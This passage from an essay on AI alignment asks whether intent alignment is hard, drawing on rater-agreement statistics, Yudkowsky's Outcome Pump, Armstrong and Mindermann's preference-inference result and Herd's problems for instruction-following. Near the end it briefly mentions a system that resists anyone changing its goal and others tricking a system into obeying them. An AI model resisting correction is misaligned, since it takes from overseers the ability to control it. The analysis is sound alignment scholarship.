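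The wide sense of "intention" also changes what the argument from unsettled intentions would prove. It covers everything that would satisfy the requester, including much of what Gabriel lists separately as preferences, so intent alignment becomes harder almost by definition, and closer to value alignment. But intent alignment still means satisfying one person, who can answer questions and object to the result. It remains open whether that is as hard as finding values that a whole society could accept.

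Others might accept that the votes don't show why raters disagree, but reply that the reason doesn't matter. On this view, developers use feedback to learn what people want, so unreliable feedback makes intent harder to learn, whatever the cause.

This is correct, and an argument that makes only this claim doesn't commit the error. But the cause determines what would fix the problem, as two of the groups with 73% agreement illustrate. In one, everyone reads the request the same way, and each rater picks the answer the requester prefers 84% of the time. In the other, there is no noise, but 16% of raters and 16% of requesters hold a second reading that reverses the choice. Suppose developers collect several votes on each pair and go with the majority.

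| Votes on each pair | Majority matches the requester, noise only | Majority matches the requester, second reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 73% |
| 3 | 93% | 79% |
| 5 | 97% | 82% |
| Very many | 100% | 84% |

Developers can solve the problem by paying for more votes when raters disagree because of independent noise, but when the request has a second reading, extra votes only make it more certain that the system learns the majority's reading, which is wrong for 16% of requesters. The system then has to find out which reading this requester has in mind, from context or by asking.

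Noise isn't always harmless, because errors average out only if they don't lean towards the wrong answer. Casper and colleagues give an example in which an evaluator always recognises that one kind of action is worth 1. Another kind is worth 10, but the evaluator recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise thinks it is worth 0. The evaluator values the second kind at 4 on average, but in a direct comparison chooses the first kind 60% of the time. A majority vote would therefore favour the worse action, and more votes would make that result more certain. The same could happen if most raters miss the best feature of an answer.

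The reply also isn't specific to intent, because unreliable feedback makes values harder to learn too. And requesters can say what they want directly, as well as by judging finished answers. Writing "shorter, please" is clearer than any comparison of two answers. Casper and colleagues note that people can convey much more in words than in a single choice, which reduces ambiguity, although imprecise speech and cultural differences in language use complicate this.

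### Difficulties that don't depend on agreement

Several well-known reasons for thinking that intent is a hard target would stand even if raters always agreed.

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines that your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. You own an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. It can't process English, so you give it a photograph of your mother and set it to increase her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

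Nobody would doubt what this request means. If a hundred raters compared the explosion with a firefighter leading her out by the stairs, all of them would choose the firefighter. But a short description of the goal omits most of what you care about, such as her life, her health, whether the rescue traumatises her, and perhaps the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality," because each added condition excludes one bad outcome and leaves others.

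If that is right, a system that grants wishes safely has to share the wisher's values. The conclusion of the argument from unsettled intentions would then be close to true, but for nearly the opposite reason. Rescuing the mother is hard to specify even though everyone knows what "get my mother out" means.

The essay is a thought experiment, and its Outcome Pump is deliberately bad at understanding language. In a May 2024 preface, Yudkowsky rejects reading the essay as a claim that a superintelligent AI would struggle to understand or predict human values. He argues that the values themselves are complex, which affects what it takes to make such a system aim at the right things. Showing that a system understands a request perfectly therefore doesn't refute his argument, because the system might still aim at something else.

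Herd suggests a partial solution, which is to instruct the system to do what the person means and to check before acting. It would describe the likely results of a major request, so the person could reject a plan that involved an explosion. He thinks this would avoid many of the problems of genies that take wishes literally, though he doesn't consider it foolproof. It depends on how well the system predicts results and on whether the person notices what is wrong with the plan.

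Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify a different difficulty that arises even with one person. They describe a human by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour, with all the person's biases and mistakes. The person's behaviour is then π = p(R). An observer has to work out both p and R from π.

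Suppose a requester always picks the shorter of two answers. Among the possible explanations are these:

- She wants short answers and chooses what she wants.
- She wants long answers and always chooses the opposite of what she wants.
- She wants nothing in particular and picks short answers by reflex.

The explanations always predict the same choices, so more observations won't separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. If we know nothing about the planner, the person could want anything. A system that acts on a guess could do great harm, because whatever it does, under some reward function it falls short of the best result by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

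Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The perverse explanation, in which a person always wants the opposite of what they pick, is about as simple as the sensible one, because reversing the planner and the reward function takes hardly any extra code. The reflex explanation is simpler than a realistic one, because it only has to describe what the person does, while a realistic explanation also has to specify which parts of that behaviour are mistakes.

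Some of these claims are only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language and the results assume a "reasonable" one, which nobody has fully defined. The paper leaves open whether people's wants can be known, but it shows that an observer needs assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour, such as that people usually choose what they want. The reward models used in RLHF rely on an assumption of this kind, because the Bradley-Terry formula gives a higher score to the answer that a rater chooses more often.

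The result doesn't depend on raters disagreeing. It also applies to a requester who makes the same choices every time, and to a group of raters who all make the same choices. A retest separates noise from stable preferences, but it doesn't reveal whether a stable choice is a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann do draw a conclusion from agreement at one point. People often agree about when someone is being irrational. Behaviour alone can't justify these judgements, so they argue that people must share some assumptions about how wants and behaviour are related. This resembles the argument from shared readings, but it is better supported, because the proof rules out the possibility that everyone inferred the answer from behaviour alone. The shared assumptions are about when people are making mistakes, so two people could hold them and still disagree about the death penalty, or about how long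 an answer should be.

Intentions can also be incomplete or misguided. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that people's intentions belong to larger plans whose details are usually filled in later. A system that works much faster than its user may reach choices the user hasn't considered yet, and then there may be no intention to discover. Other intentions are clear but irrational, misinformed or harmful, and the system would do better not to act on them.

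The four problems that Herd lists for instruction-following don't depend on rater agreement either. A system that cares only about finishing its last instruction has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change its goal. Developers have to define whose instructions count, and stop others from tricking the system into obeying them. Many people may end up in control of extremely powerful systems and give foolish or malicious orders. Developers also train systems to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems all at once, and the effects are hard to predict.

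Herd addresses disagreement between people at one point in his list, where he asks how a system should resolve conflicting instructions when a group has authority over it. One company director might tell the system to close a factory while another tells it to keep the factory open. Both instructions are clear, and everyone involved may understand them perfectly.
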